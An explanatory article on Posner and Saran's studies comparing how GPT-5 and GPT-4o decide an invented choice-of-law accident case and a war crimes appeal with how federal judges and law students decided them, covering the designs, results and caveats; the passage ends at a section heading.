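# The study that found GPT-5 follows the law more accurately than human judges

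## What did the study find?

Posner and Saran found in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 gave the answer counted as legally correct in all 200 of its attempts at an invented car-accident case. Sixty-one US federal judges had decided the same case some years before, and 52% of them gave that answer. In the case, a passenger had been badly hurt in a crash, and the only question was whether her compensation came under the law of Kansas, which limited payment for pain and suffering, or the law of Nebraska, which did not.

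With only two answers available, 52% is about what guessing would produce. Of the 61 judges, 32 gave the designated answer, and 61 coin tosses would match it 30 or 31 times on average. Posner and Saran got GPT-5's 200 answers by running eight versions of a single dispute 25 times each, so its percentage is based on repeated answers from one program. The judges' percentage is based on 61 different people, who each saw one version once.

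### The authors and the paper

Eric Posner holds a chair at the University of Chicago Law School. Shivam Saran, now an independent researcher in New York, was also at the law school when the two wrote their first paper on the subject, *Judge AI* (2025). For that paper, they gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal. Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work; a car accident case is much closer.

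Posner and Saran took both the case and the human results from an earlier experiment, which Klerman and Spamann (2022) describe in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. Those two law professors gave federal judges a realistic file and 50 minutes to reach a decision, and concluded that they had "at best weak evidence that the law matters". Posner and Saran submitted the same documents, word for word, to GPT-5.

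Posner and Saran first circulated their study as a working paper in February 2026. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* accepted it on 5 October 2026, and a copy went up on the preprint server arXiv in November. In the February abstract, they wrote that the model "adheres to the legally correct outcome significantly more often than human judges". In the accepted version, they qualified this claim by adding "as determined by the experimental design" after "outcome". They kept the next sentence, in which they report that the model made no errors.

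The added words matter because they tell people who read only the abstract where the correct answer came from. The idea behind them was already in the February text, which included a warning that a judge's departure from the designated answer "may not always reflect true lawlessness". The accepted article keeps that warning.

### Language models, formalists and realists

A large language model (LLM), like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a great deal of text that answers a written prompt with text. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In the experiment, its prompt was the case file, and it answered "Kansas" or "Nebraska" with a paragraph of reasons.

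The "formalism" in the paper's title is an old term in legal theory for deciding a case by the applicable legal rule or precedent alone, whatever the result. Suppose a library charges a fee for every late book, and a borrower returns one two days late after a stay in hospital. A formalist librarian would charge the fee. A colleague might waive it because the borrower was ill, or because they think fining sick people is bad policy.

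Legal realism is the view that judges' decisions are also shaped by factors such as policy, morality, ideology and sympathy. It is mainly a claim about how judges behave. Someone who watched the library desk for a year and reported that a good hospital story usually gets the fee waived would be making a realist observation, whether or not they approved. Posner and Saran also call a judge "realist" if nonlegal factors influence the judge's decisions.

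Grant and Wischik, who compare legal formalism with computing, describe its starting point as the observation that law involves rules and the idea that a lawyer's or judge's task is to apply those rules to facts. Few people dispute this starting point, but people disagree about whether it describes all of judging, and whether it should.

An experiment can provide some evidence on the first of these disputes. The researcher changes a fact that should decide the case under the law, and separately changes one that should make no difference, such as how likeable one of the parties is. A formalist's decisions will change in response to the first but not the second. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner summed up the earlier war crimes experiment in a public lecture in April 2026 by saying, "The AI was a formalist." The car-accident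 experiment showed the same pattern more clearly, since GPT-5's decisions followed the designated law every time.

### Rules and standards

Legal directives are broadly either rules or standards, and the experiment used one of each. A rule determines the answer once a few facts are known, while a standard requires the judge to weigh several considerations. "Be home by eleven" is a rule, and a parent needs only a clock to apply it. "Be home at a reasonable hour" is a standard. To apply it, the parent has to consider whether there is school in the morning, how far away the party is and who is driving, and two sensible parents may disagree even if both understand the instruction.

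For this reason, lawyers generally expect rules to constrain judges more than standards do, and it is simpler to say that a judge applying a rule got it wrong. A teenager who comes home at half past eleven has clearly broken the first instruction, but people could argue about whether that breaks the second. Posner and Saran have a similar doubt about the half of their experiment that used a standard.

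### Choice of law

The legal question in the case is one of choice of law, the field that determines which state's law governs a dispute connected with several states. Suppose a man in Ohio orders a ladder from a shop in Texas and falls off it at a cabin in Michigan. If the three states have different laws on what an injured customer can recover, the court must choose which law to apply before it can work out what he is owed. It may well apply the law of a state other than its own.

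American courts once answered such questions mostly with a rule. For an accident, they applied the law of the place where it happened. Spamann and Klerman explain in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a short summary published by Lutzi (2023), that this approach prevailed in the United States until the 1960s and still applies in much of the world. Modern American doctrine tends to use an open-ended standard instead, and courts look for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Critics predicted that judges would use the extra discretion in biased ways, for instance to favour plaintiffs, the people who sue.

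Some states still use the old place-of-accident rule and others use the newer most-significant-relationship standard, so a researcher can put almost the same accident before judges under both. In the experiment, some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which uses the older rule, and others that they sat in South Dakota, which uses the newer standard.

### Eight versions of one case

The experiment has a factorial design, which varies several factors at once and covers every combination of them. For example, a baker who wants to know what makes a loaf rise might try two flours, two oven temperatures and two resting times, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 loaves. To measure the flour's effect, the baker compares the four loaves made with one flour to the four made with the other. Both groups have the same mix of temperatures and resting times, so these can't explain the difference. The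 baker can also see whether one factor's effect depends on another, such as whether a long rest helps only one of the flours.

Klerman and Spamann built their accident case the same way, varying three factors: the state where the court sat (which determined whether a rule or a standard applied), the state where the accident happened, and which party seemed more sympathetic. This produced eight versions, called conditions. They randomly assigned judges to conditions, and Posner and Saran later ran each condition 25 times with GPT-5, for a total of 200 runs.

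The headline numbers are easier to interpret because three simple strategies would each score 50%. Always answering "Nebraska" would do so because Nebraska is the designated answer in four of the conditions and Kansas in the other four. Always picking the state where the accident happened would too, because that state is always the designated answer in Wyoming and never in South Dakota. So would always siding with the more sympathetic party.

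A simple habit, such as always applying one state's law, could not have produced GPT-5's score. To be right all 200 times, its answers had to change with the combination of where the court was and where the accident happened. The judges' 52% is harder to interpret. Guessing would give roughly that figure, and so would a consistent preference for one state's law, or a mixture of careful judges and confused ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires the results for each condition.

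### What "accurately" means here

GPT-5 followed the law more accurately than the judges in the sense that its answers more often matched those researchers had fixed in advance. Klerman and Spamann chose those answers when they designed the case. Posner and Saran adopted them, along with the definition of an error as a departure from the law, so that they could compare the two sets of results. The share of matching decisions, which can be called the law-following rate, depends only on the one-word decision. Posner and Saran read the written reasons separately.

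The study left out much of what trial judges do. Nobody testified, and there was no conflicting evidence to sort out. According to the file, an earlier judge had made findings of fact before stepping down because of a health problem, and had put the passenger's pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Legal research was unnecessary because the file contained a memorandum from each side and the full text of every case and statute they cited. This matters for GPT-5 because LLMs are known to invent citations, and the University of Chicago Law School notes that courts increasingly receive filings that contain invented ones. The study tested whether GPT-5 could read a closed file, pick out the facts that the doctrine makes decisive and apply the doctrine to them.

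The law-following rate also does not measure whether a decision was just. Choosing Kansas law over Nebraska law would have cut the passenger's $750,000 to $250,000. If a judge knew the designated answer was Kansas but chose Nebraska because the limit seemed unfair to someone with serious injuries, that decision counts as an error. So does the decision of a judge who chose Nebraska after losing track of where the parties had been living. Posner and Saran consider both explanations, but the 52% rate does not distinguish between them.

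Posner and Saran give two reasons for using an experiment. In real cases, it is often unclear what the legally correct outcome was, let alone whether the judge reached it. An invented case also lets researchers change one fact and keep the rest the same, which real cases don't allow. However, the 200 out of 200 result covers only one legal question in one invented dispute, and a finding about judging in general would need much more evidence.

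### GPT-5's place in time

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese-language version of its launch announcement. Posner and Saran ran their experiment that year. They had begun the project with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model. When they wrote up the new results, they described GPT-5 as the company's latest model and "one of the most advanced models" available.

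OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and presented it as a major advance (Fox Business, *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). GPT-5, the model in the study, was already a generation old in the month the arXiv copy appeared.

GPT-5 got the highest possible score on this test, so the model's age matters less than it usually would. Newer models could be expected to match that score, but the published results do not include them. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, years before anyone could have given the same file to a language model like GPT-5.

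## What had the authors found earlier with GPT-4o?

Before the car accident case, Posner and Saran had tried the same method on an older model, GPT-4o. For *Judge AI*, which they circulated in January 2025 and published in the *Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis* in 2026, they had it decide a war crimes appeal that federal judges and law students had decided in earlier experiments. GPT-4o's decisions shifted with the precedent in the file and barely changed with the defendant's character. The students' decisions had followed the same pattern, while the judges' had shifted with the defendant's character and barely changed with the precedent.

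### A general who supplied another army

Holger Spamann, who later co-wrote the car-accident study, and Lars Klöhn, a law professor in Berlin, designed the case and reported the judges' decisions in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They modelled their appeal on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the general staff of the Yugoslav army during the war in Bosnia. His army supplied Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013, holding that his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes and that the prosecution had not proved this.

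Suppose a woman lends her van every week to a cousin who makes deliveries with it and, as she knows, also burgles houses. She has helped him burgle in a practical sense. Whether she has aided and abetted burglary depends on whether the law requires only knowing and substantial help, or help aimed at the burglaries themselves.

In the fictional appeal, both sides accepted that the general's help was not aimed at the crimes, so only the legal question remained. Spamann and Klöhn reproduce the two briefs in their *Online Appendix*. The defence argued that states routinely give one another military aid, and that without the requirement any leader who approved a shipment could go to prison for what a foreign army did with it. The prosecution replied that hardly any aid is useful only for crime, so the requirement would shield almost everyone who supplies a murderous army from liability.

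Each judge also received one of two real decisions by the tribunal's Appeals Chamber. In *Šainović*, the chamber reviewed the case law at length and concluded that specific direction is not part of the offence, which favours upholding the conviction. In *Vasiljević*, it defined aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" to assist a certain crime, which favours reversing the conviction. The briefs presented both decisions as issued two weeks after the conviction, though *Vasiljević* dates from 2004.

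Judges could justify not following either decision. The defence could argue that the man convicted in *Šainović* had helped members of his own army, whereas this general had helped a different one. The prosecution could argue that the court in *Vasiljević* had defined aiding and abetting only in passing, to contrast it with another form of liability, and lawyers give such passing remarks (dicta) less weight. In a later paper on the same case, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) rated *Šainović* as a very strong precedent and *Vasiljević* as a limited one.

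The experiment also varied the defendant. Ante Horvat was a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who chaired a nationalist party after he retired, mocked the tribunal, and told it he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Their conduct during the war was otherwise the same. A court may consider remorse when sentencing, but Spamann and Klöhn treated it as irrelevant to whether the defendant had committed the crime. Posner and Saran are a little less sure, because a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent. Neither the judges nor GPT-4o gave that as a reason.

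Two precedents and two defendants make four conditions. In two of them, law and sympathy favour the same outcome, so a formalist and a realist should both tend to affirm Vuković's conviction under *Šainović* and to reverse Horvat's under *Vasiljević*. The other two conditions help distinguish the formalist from the realist. If the precedent favours conviction and the defendant is the likeable Horvat, a formalist should be more inclined to affirm and a realist to reverse. If the precedent favours acquittal and the defendant is Vuković, a formalist should lean towards reversing and a realist towards affirming. These are only tendencies, since a judge may give some weight to both law and sympathy.

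### What the judges and students did

Spamann ran the experiment during a Harvard seminar for federal judges. They read the file on iPads and had 50 minutes to decide and write a paragraph of reasons. Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors whom Spamann surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, the statute and sometimes policy, but never the defendant's character.

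The size of the gap depends on whether one corrects the entries of three judges who seem to have recorded the wrong decision. One of them called the *Šainović* court's conclusion well reasoned and found no reason to depart from it, but then entered a reversal. Spamann and Klöhn later corrected these entries. In the corrected data, which Posner and Saran use, judges upheld Vuković's conviction about 93% of the time and Horvat's about 56%, so the gap is closer to 37 points.

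The number of judges also changed, from 32 in the abstract that Harvard Law School lists for Spamann and Klöhn's 2016 paper to 31 in later papers. The missing judge seems to have been in the group that saw Horvat with *Šainović*, because the appendix has 11 entries for that group and the later percentages fit a group of ten. The most likely explanation is a clean-up of the data, since one of the 11 entries is blank and another is worded so much like an entry from a different group that the same judge may have written both.

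One result fits neither formalism nor realism. The judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal (5 of 6 judges, or 83%) than when it favoured upholding the conviction (4 of 10, or 40%). But the groups were so small that a few different votes would have erased the difference.

Experimenters often use students in place of judges because judges are hard to recruit. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) tested whether that works by giving 91 students at elite American law schools the same appeal the judges had decided. Spamann and Klöhn got "diametrically opposed results". The students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no sign of sympathy. The students also moved through the documents differently and wrote different kinds of reasons, so Spamann and Klöhn concluded that students cannot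 stand in for judges in research on legal reasoning.

The judges look less extreme in a bigger experiment. *Judges in the Lab* (2021), by Spamann and colleagues, gave the appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 from the United States. Across the whole group, judges affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction only nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's. Some judges outside the United States received a third, much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the real *Perišić* ruling on the same facts. Even that lowered the affirmance rate by only six points compared with *Šainović*, and *Vasiljević* lowered it by five. None of these three differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

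The response to precedent was therefore still weak in a sample almost ten times as large, but the response to the defendant was much smaller. Posner and Saran compare GPT-4o with the small American group, where the response to the defendant was strongest.

### GPT-4o's hundred decisions

Posner and Saran wanted to give GPT-4o the same file as the judges, but it was too long. An LLM processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-4o could process at most 128,000 at once. The trial judgment alone ran to about 229,000 tokens, and the precedents averaged 54,000. They had GPT-4o summarise the trial judgment, in two halves, and the precedent. They then gave it these summaries with the full text of the statute, the agreed facts and both briefs. They told it that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and asked for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

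Posner and Saran ran each of the four conditions 25 times, for 100 runs in all. The answers could differ between runs because an LLM's word choice is partly random. They set the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 2. They also reran the experiment at 0.3 and 1.0 and found no significant difference. Later, they repeated the original 100 runs with the same random seeds, which should in principle have reproduced every answer. Instead, 24 of the decisions changed, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

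The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction. Posner and Saran mostly report differences between the groups, and these rates follow from those differences.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
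| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent favoured affirming and 76% when it favoured reversing. The 22-point difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The difference between the two defendants was only six points, with Horvat worse off, and was not significant. A regression that Posner and Saran borrowed from Spamann and Klöhn gave the same two differences for GPT-4o. For the judges, the estimated effect of swapping Horvat for Vuković was 35 points in favour of conviction. Posner and Saran could also reject the hypothesis that GPT-4o and the judges responded alike to the two factors (p = 0.0007 in the simplest version of the regression). They found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the students in any condition.

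Posner and Saran acknowledge that the statistics for GPT-4o describe how stable a single model is, so these p-values need careful interpretation. The contrast with the judges also comes largely from the first row of the table, where the gap was 60 points. That figure depends on ten judges, six of whom let Horvat go. In the other three conditions, the gaps were 4, 3 and 16 points.

GPT-4o was also much less consistently formalist than GPT-5 later proved to be. When the precedent favoured reversal, it reversed in only 12 of 50 runs. Scoring decisions by whether they matched the precedent, as the accident study later scored them against the designated law, gives GPT-4o 61%, the students about 65% and the judges 42%. Always affirming would have scored 50%. A decision against the precedent was not necessarily a mistake, because neither precedent was binding and *Vasiljević* was the weaker of the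 two. Posner and Saran also suspect that GPT-4o was biased towards affirming, since appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review and an LLM's training text would reflect that.

The written reasons look more uniformly legalistic than the decisions. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students, and it cited the statute more often than either group. It never discussed policy, while judges did so 16% of the time and students 63%, even though the students' votes followed the law. No explanation in any of the three groups gave sympathy as a reason, including those from the judges whose votes seem to have reflected it. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, but Posner and Saran found no run in which GPT-4o did so.

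Some readers wondered whether GPT-4o had copied the earlier papers' results from its training text. Posner and Saran gave it the materials and asked which study had used them, and it could not identify the study. They add that there would be no reason for it to copy the students rather than the judges. It does not seem to have copied the outcome of the real case either, because the tribunal's Appeals Chamber acquitted Perišić, while GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 87 of 100 runs.

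### Trying to make it decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then rewrote the instructions in several ways to see whether GPT-4o would decide more like the judges. Their baseline was the original experiment, in which GPT-4o's affirmance rates differed from the judges' by an average of 21 percentage points across the four conditions.

They first asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would affirm, instead of deciding the case itself. It answered 18 in three of the conditions and 17 in the fourth, so its prediction barely changed with the precedent or the defendant. The average gap grew to 23 points. The answers may simply reflect the fact that appeal courts mostly affirm.

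Next they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do so too. The gap fell to 18 points, the smallest of any attempt, but GPT-4o still treated the two defendants alike. The gap shrank because GPT-4o stopped responding to the precedent, and so resembled the judges in ignoring the law. Its explanations often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Two reworded versions, one of which asked specifically about remorse, made no significant difference.

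The most inventive attempt used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In Fuller's story, trapped cavers kill and eat one of their party to survive. Five judges, each with a different philosophy of law, disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o read the article and predicted how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal when the precedent favoured conviction. It predicted that the two formalists would affirm, two others would reverse, one on moral grounds and one on practical grounds, and the fifth would be undecided. Posner and Saran thought its labels were slightly inaccurate but that it applied the philosophies reasonably.

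Although GPT-4o could describe a judge who would acquit Horvat, it upheld the conviction every time Posner and Saran told it to adopt one of the philosophies and decide the case itself. When told to be a legal realist, it wrote about the social and political consequences of the decision, then used them to explain why the precedent was right. A human realist who thought the precedent was good policy might have done the same, but GPT-4o upheld the conviction under every philosophy.

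Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of a judge. It then disagreed with the conviction much more often when the precedent favoured reversal, which made it even more formalist. It also showed a sympathy effect, which none of the other rewritten instructions produced. Posner and Saran see this as a step towards human judging, and joke that GPT-4o acted more like a judge when it wasn't asked to be one. By their own description, however, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges had been harder on the unsympathetic one. Unless that description contains a mistake, the effect ran in the opposite direction, and GPT-4o resembled the judges in little more than being influenced by the defendant's character.

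Finally, they told GPT-4o to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment, in case the role of judge was constraining it. It again followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. In a footnote, they mention that they also asked it to decide a case unethically, and that it responded with a lecture and then a decision surrounded by disclaimers.

In these failed attempts, Posner and Saran changed only the wording of the prompt and did not retrain the model on judges' decisions. They explain that published opinions would have been a poor guide anyway, because judges do not write down that they felt sorry for someone.

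### Other models

By the time the paper went to press, GPT-4o was well out of date, so Posner and Saran ran the appeal on six more models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, each at two temperatures. With two extra GPT-4o runs, this made 14 replications, and in 12 of them the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

The two exceptions both came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without step-by-step reasoning. At one temperature, a setting that controls randomness, its results were within seven points of the judges' on average, and both sympathy and precedent influenced its decisions. At the other, sympathy had no apparent effect, and the model tended to decide against the precedent. Because a small change in temperature altered its decisions this much, GPT-4.1 probably hasn't learned to judge like a human.

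A model can also be "closer to students" than to judges and still differ greatly from the students. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, differed from the students by 33 points on average and from the judges by about 60. A model that followed the precedent in every run would have differed from them by roughly 35 and 58 points. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore probably close to a perfect formalist in this case, following the precedent much more consistently than the students did.

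Some newer models did respond to the defendant. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was harder on Vuković at both temperatures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on Horvat at one temperature and showed no effect at the other. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues about character because it worked from summaries, whereas these models could read everything in full. This explanation seems to conflict with their own account of the method, because the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word.

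### From "formalist" to "competent"

Posner and Saran changed how they described their result between the two versions of the paper. In the January 2025 abstract, they reported that they had tried "with no success" to make GPT-4o act more like human judges, and they ended with "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge." In the published abstract, they removed both sentences and described GPT-4o as "a competent judge who applies precedent correctly" and disregards sympathy, as the students did.

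The two abstracts are based on the same main results, but a reader who saw only the first would think GPT-4o had fallen short of human judges, while a reader of the second might think it had beaten them. The word "correctly" also describes the direction in which GPT-4o's decisions moved better than it describes the decisions themselves, since the model affirmed in 38 of the 50 runs where the precedent pointed against affirming.

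The body of the published article is more cautious than its abstract. In it, Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students suggests it is "not ready for prime time". They reason that if following the precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make law students better judges too, which they do not believe. The experiment could not settle the much older dispute over whether experienced judges are right to bend the law.

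Posner and Saran (2025) had taken a similar view in February 2025 in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of their paper posted on a Columbia Law School blog. Anthropic's Claude wrote the summary from the paper, and they lightly edited it. Claude's text described GPT-4o as "a strict formalist" and suggested that it could be valuable where strict rule application is desirable. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

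### An unusual case for a judge

The finding about GPT-4o came from a single appeal, and a strange one for American federal judges. In his invitation, Spamann told them he hoped they would be completely unfamiliar with the law involved. He planned to run the same study in other countries, so he needed a case that favoured no country's judges. A judge who already knew the answer would also have had no need for the precedent in the file.

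But the same choice makes it harder to interpret the judges' decisions. A judge who knows little about a tribunal, and has less than an hour to learn, may fall back on a general sense of who deserves punishment. One participant wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual time for review. The judges were also free to reject the precedents, so a judge could decide against them and still be following the law.

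In their second study, Posner and Saran responded to the complaint about the unusual case by using a dispute that an American trial judge might hear.

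## What were the 61 federal judges asked to decide?

The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law set the compensation for Beatrice Parker, who was severely injured when her friend Gary Rodgers crashed the car they were in. Klerman and Spamann invented the accident and presented it to federal judges in 2017 and 2018. Their article appeared online in August 2022 and in print in 2024.

### Parker and Rodgers

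The file included a gruesome description of Parker's injuries. An earlier judge had valued her non-economic damages, which compensate for harm other than financial losses such as hospital fees and lost wages, at $750,000. That included $500,000 for pain and suffering, of which $300,000 was for past suffering and $200,000 for future suffering. The rest was $50,000 for scars and disfigurement and $200,000 because she could no longer enjoy life as she had.

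Nebraska law allowed Parker the whole $750,000, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000. Rodgers would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself.

The cap was an actual law when the judges took part. The Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019, ruling that it violated a plaintiff's right to have a jury determine damages.

At the time of the accident, Parker and Rodgers both lived in one of these two states, and the crash happened in the other. Rodgers then moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, so Parker sued there. Under the Supreme Court's *Klaxon* decision, a federal court hearing this kind of dispute has to use the choice-of-law doctrine of the state where it sits. A judge in the hypothetical Wyoming court therefore had to use Wyoming's doctrine to choose between the laws of two other states.

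### Why choice of law?

American scholars have long complained about this field. In *Myth of Mess?*, Whytock (2009) describes the conventional wisdom that legal doctrine has little influence on which law judges choose, and that judges are biased towards domestic law, domestic parties and plaintiffs. He argues that this view is wrong for at least one part of the field, international choice of law.

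Much of the criticism concerns open-ended standards like South Dakota's. Klerman and Spamann write that critics such as the law professor Lea Brilmayer expected the older place-of-accident rule to be more predictable and leave less room for bias.

In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman (2023) tested courts for three alleged biases: towards residents of the state where the court sits, towards plaintiffs, and towards that state's own law. He used a database of real vehicle accident cases and what he calls the first experiment on choice of law, evidently the one with the 61 judges. The cases date from between 1963 and 2018, according to TLB's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law* (2022), a post on a transnational litigation blog. Klerman found some bias towards residents in state courts but not federal ones, some bias towards plaintiffs in both, and none towards the court's own law.

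Real cases are hard to compare, though, because the accidents that reach court in one state may differ from those in another. Klerman and Spamann avoided this problem by giving every judge nearly the same accident. They also removed one of the alleged biases, favouring the law of the home state, by never setting the court in Kansas or Nebraska.

They also wanted to answer a broader question: whether the law influences judges' decisions at all. Testing that requires two versions of a case that have opposite legal answers but are otherwise as similar as possible. Making the driver drunk in one version may change the legal answer, but it also makes the driver look worse, so a judge who ignored the law entirely might still decide the two versions differently. Moving the crash across a state border can reverse the legal answer without making anyone look better or worse.

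### How the eight versions differed

Klerman and Spamann varied the location of the court, the location of the accident, and which party was more sympathetic. When they moved the accident, they also moved the friends' home, so the crash never happened in the state where both friends lived, known in law as their common domicile.

To vary sympathy, the researchers changed details about the parties' lives, such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, cared for a sick aunt or worked as a bouncer, or had inherited a small house or a large estate. One party was always sympathetic and the other unsympathetic. Because there was no neutral version, the contrast was as strong as these details could make it, so any effect of sympathy had a good chance of showing up.

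The table lists the eight conditions and the number of judges who decided each one. The "designated answer" is the one Klerman and Spamann counted as legally correct.

| Court sits in | Accident in | Both parties lived in | More sympathetic party | Designated answer | Answer that helps the sympathetic party | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | Nebraska | 3 |
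| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | Kansas | 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | Nebraska | 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | Kansas | 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | Nebraska | 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | Kansas | 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | Nebraska | 11 |
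| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | Kansas | 12 |

The judges were assigned unevenly, with 48 in South Dakota and 13 in Wyoming. If each judge had had an even chance of getting either state, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments, so it must have come from the way the researchers set up the assignment. The Wyoming results are fragile because one judge's vote changes the law-following rate there by almost eight percentage points, compared with about two in South Dakota.

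### One crash, two answers

Suppose the crash happened in Kansas, and Parker and Rodgers both lived in Nebraska.

If Rodgers then moved to Wyoming, the judge has to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Kansas, so the cap applies and Parker gets $250,000. Where the two friends lived and how they knew each other don't matter.

If Rodgers moved to South Dakota instead, the judge has to find the state with the most significant relationship to the accident and the parties. This test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American doctrine. The Restatement lists contacts to consider:

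- where the injury occurred (Kansas)
- where the conduct that caused it occurred (Kansas)
- where the parties lived (Nebraska)
- where their relationship, if they had one, was centred (Nebraska)

Simply counting these contacts produces a tie. But according to the Restatement's comment on damages, when both parties live in the same state, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship, particularly if they have a special relationship centred there.

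The file included two cases in which South Dakota's Supreme Court had adopted this comment. In *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter* (1992), a South Dakotan was injured in Missouri while getting off a bus owned by a South Dakota company, and the court applied South Dakota law. In *Selle v. Pierce* (1993), one Nebraskan sued another over a defamatory letter sent to South Dakota. The court applied Nebraska law, although the letter had damaged the plaintiff's reputation in South Dakota. By the same reasoning, Nebraska law should govern Parker's claim, and she would get $750,000.

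Parker's award therefore triples if Rodgers moves to South Dakota rather than Wyoming. If the crash had instead happened in Nebraska and the friends had lived in Kansas, Parker would get the full amount in Wyoming and the capped amount in South Dakota.

Rodgers's move should not otherwise affect the South Dakota analysis, because that analysis depends on where the parties lived at the time of the accident. A judge who considered where they lived at the time of the lawsuit would wrongly conclude that they had no common domicile.

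Klerman and Spamann argue that common domicile has almost become a rule in South Dakota, though they accept that the Restatement's wording gives a reluctant judge some discretion. Posner and Saran are less sure that the standard permits only one answer.

Klerman and Spamann recognise another weakness in the comparison between the two states, which is that the doctrines differ in content as well as form. Wyoming has a rule that favours the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that favours the law of the common domicile. A judge who feels that the law of the place of the accident ought to govern would follow the law every time in Wyoming and break it every time in South Dakota, even if rules and standards bound that judge equally. To separate the effect of form from that of content, the experiment would have needed something like a third state with a firm rule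 in favour of common domicile.

### The file and the judges

Klerman and Spamann wrote the two memoranda and the findings of the earlier judge, the fictional Fred Simmons. In the memoranda, Rodgers's lawyers argued for Kansas law and Parker's for Nebraska law. All the differences between conditions were in these three documents. The accompanying cases and statutes were real.

Each side argued for the same law in every version, even when the designated answer went against it. In the South Dakota versions, the party who wanted the accident state's law tried to distinguish *Chambers* and *Selle*, arguing roughly that the wrong or the injury in those cases was spread across several states, while this accident was concentrated in one.

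That party also cited *Peters v. Peters*, in which a couple from New York had an accident in Hawaii. The Hawaii court applied its own state's law, partly because the couple had bought insurance from a Hawaii car rental agency and the insurer would have expected Hawaii law to apply. Parker and Rodgers's car seems to have been a rental too, since one judge noted that it came from the state where they crashed. Both sides had cited some authority, so the judges could not find the designated answer just by checking which side had done so.

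The judges had 50 minutes to read the materials, choose which state's law to apply and write a short explanation. Klerman and Spamann describe this as a relatively long time, which is fair for an experiment. It is short for a real case, in which a judge could also consult law clerks and colleagues. Posner and Saran therefore caution that the results may not fully capture how judges decide in practice.

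The participants included district judges, who preside over trials; magistrate judges, who assist them and handle some cases themselves; circuit judges, who hear appeals; and bankruptcy judges, who deal with insolvency. The accident lawsuit would therefore have been closer to the daily work of some participants than of others.

A judge who got the answer wrong would face no consequences, such as reversal by a higher court or coverage in a newspaper. This makes the experiment less like a real court, but it also helps show how strongly the law guides judges without outside pressure. A database summary of Klerman and Spamann's article links its findings to earlier research suggesting that the law has limited "internal force" without appeals or public scrutiny.

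### What each hypothesis predicts

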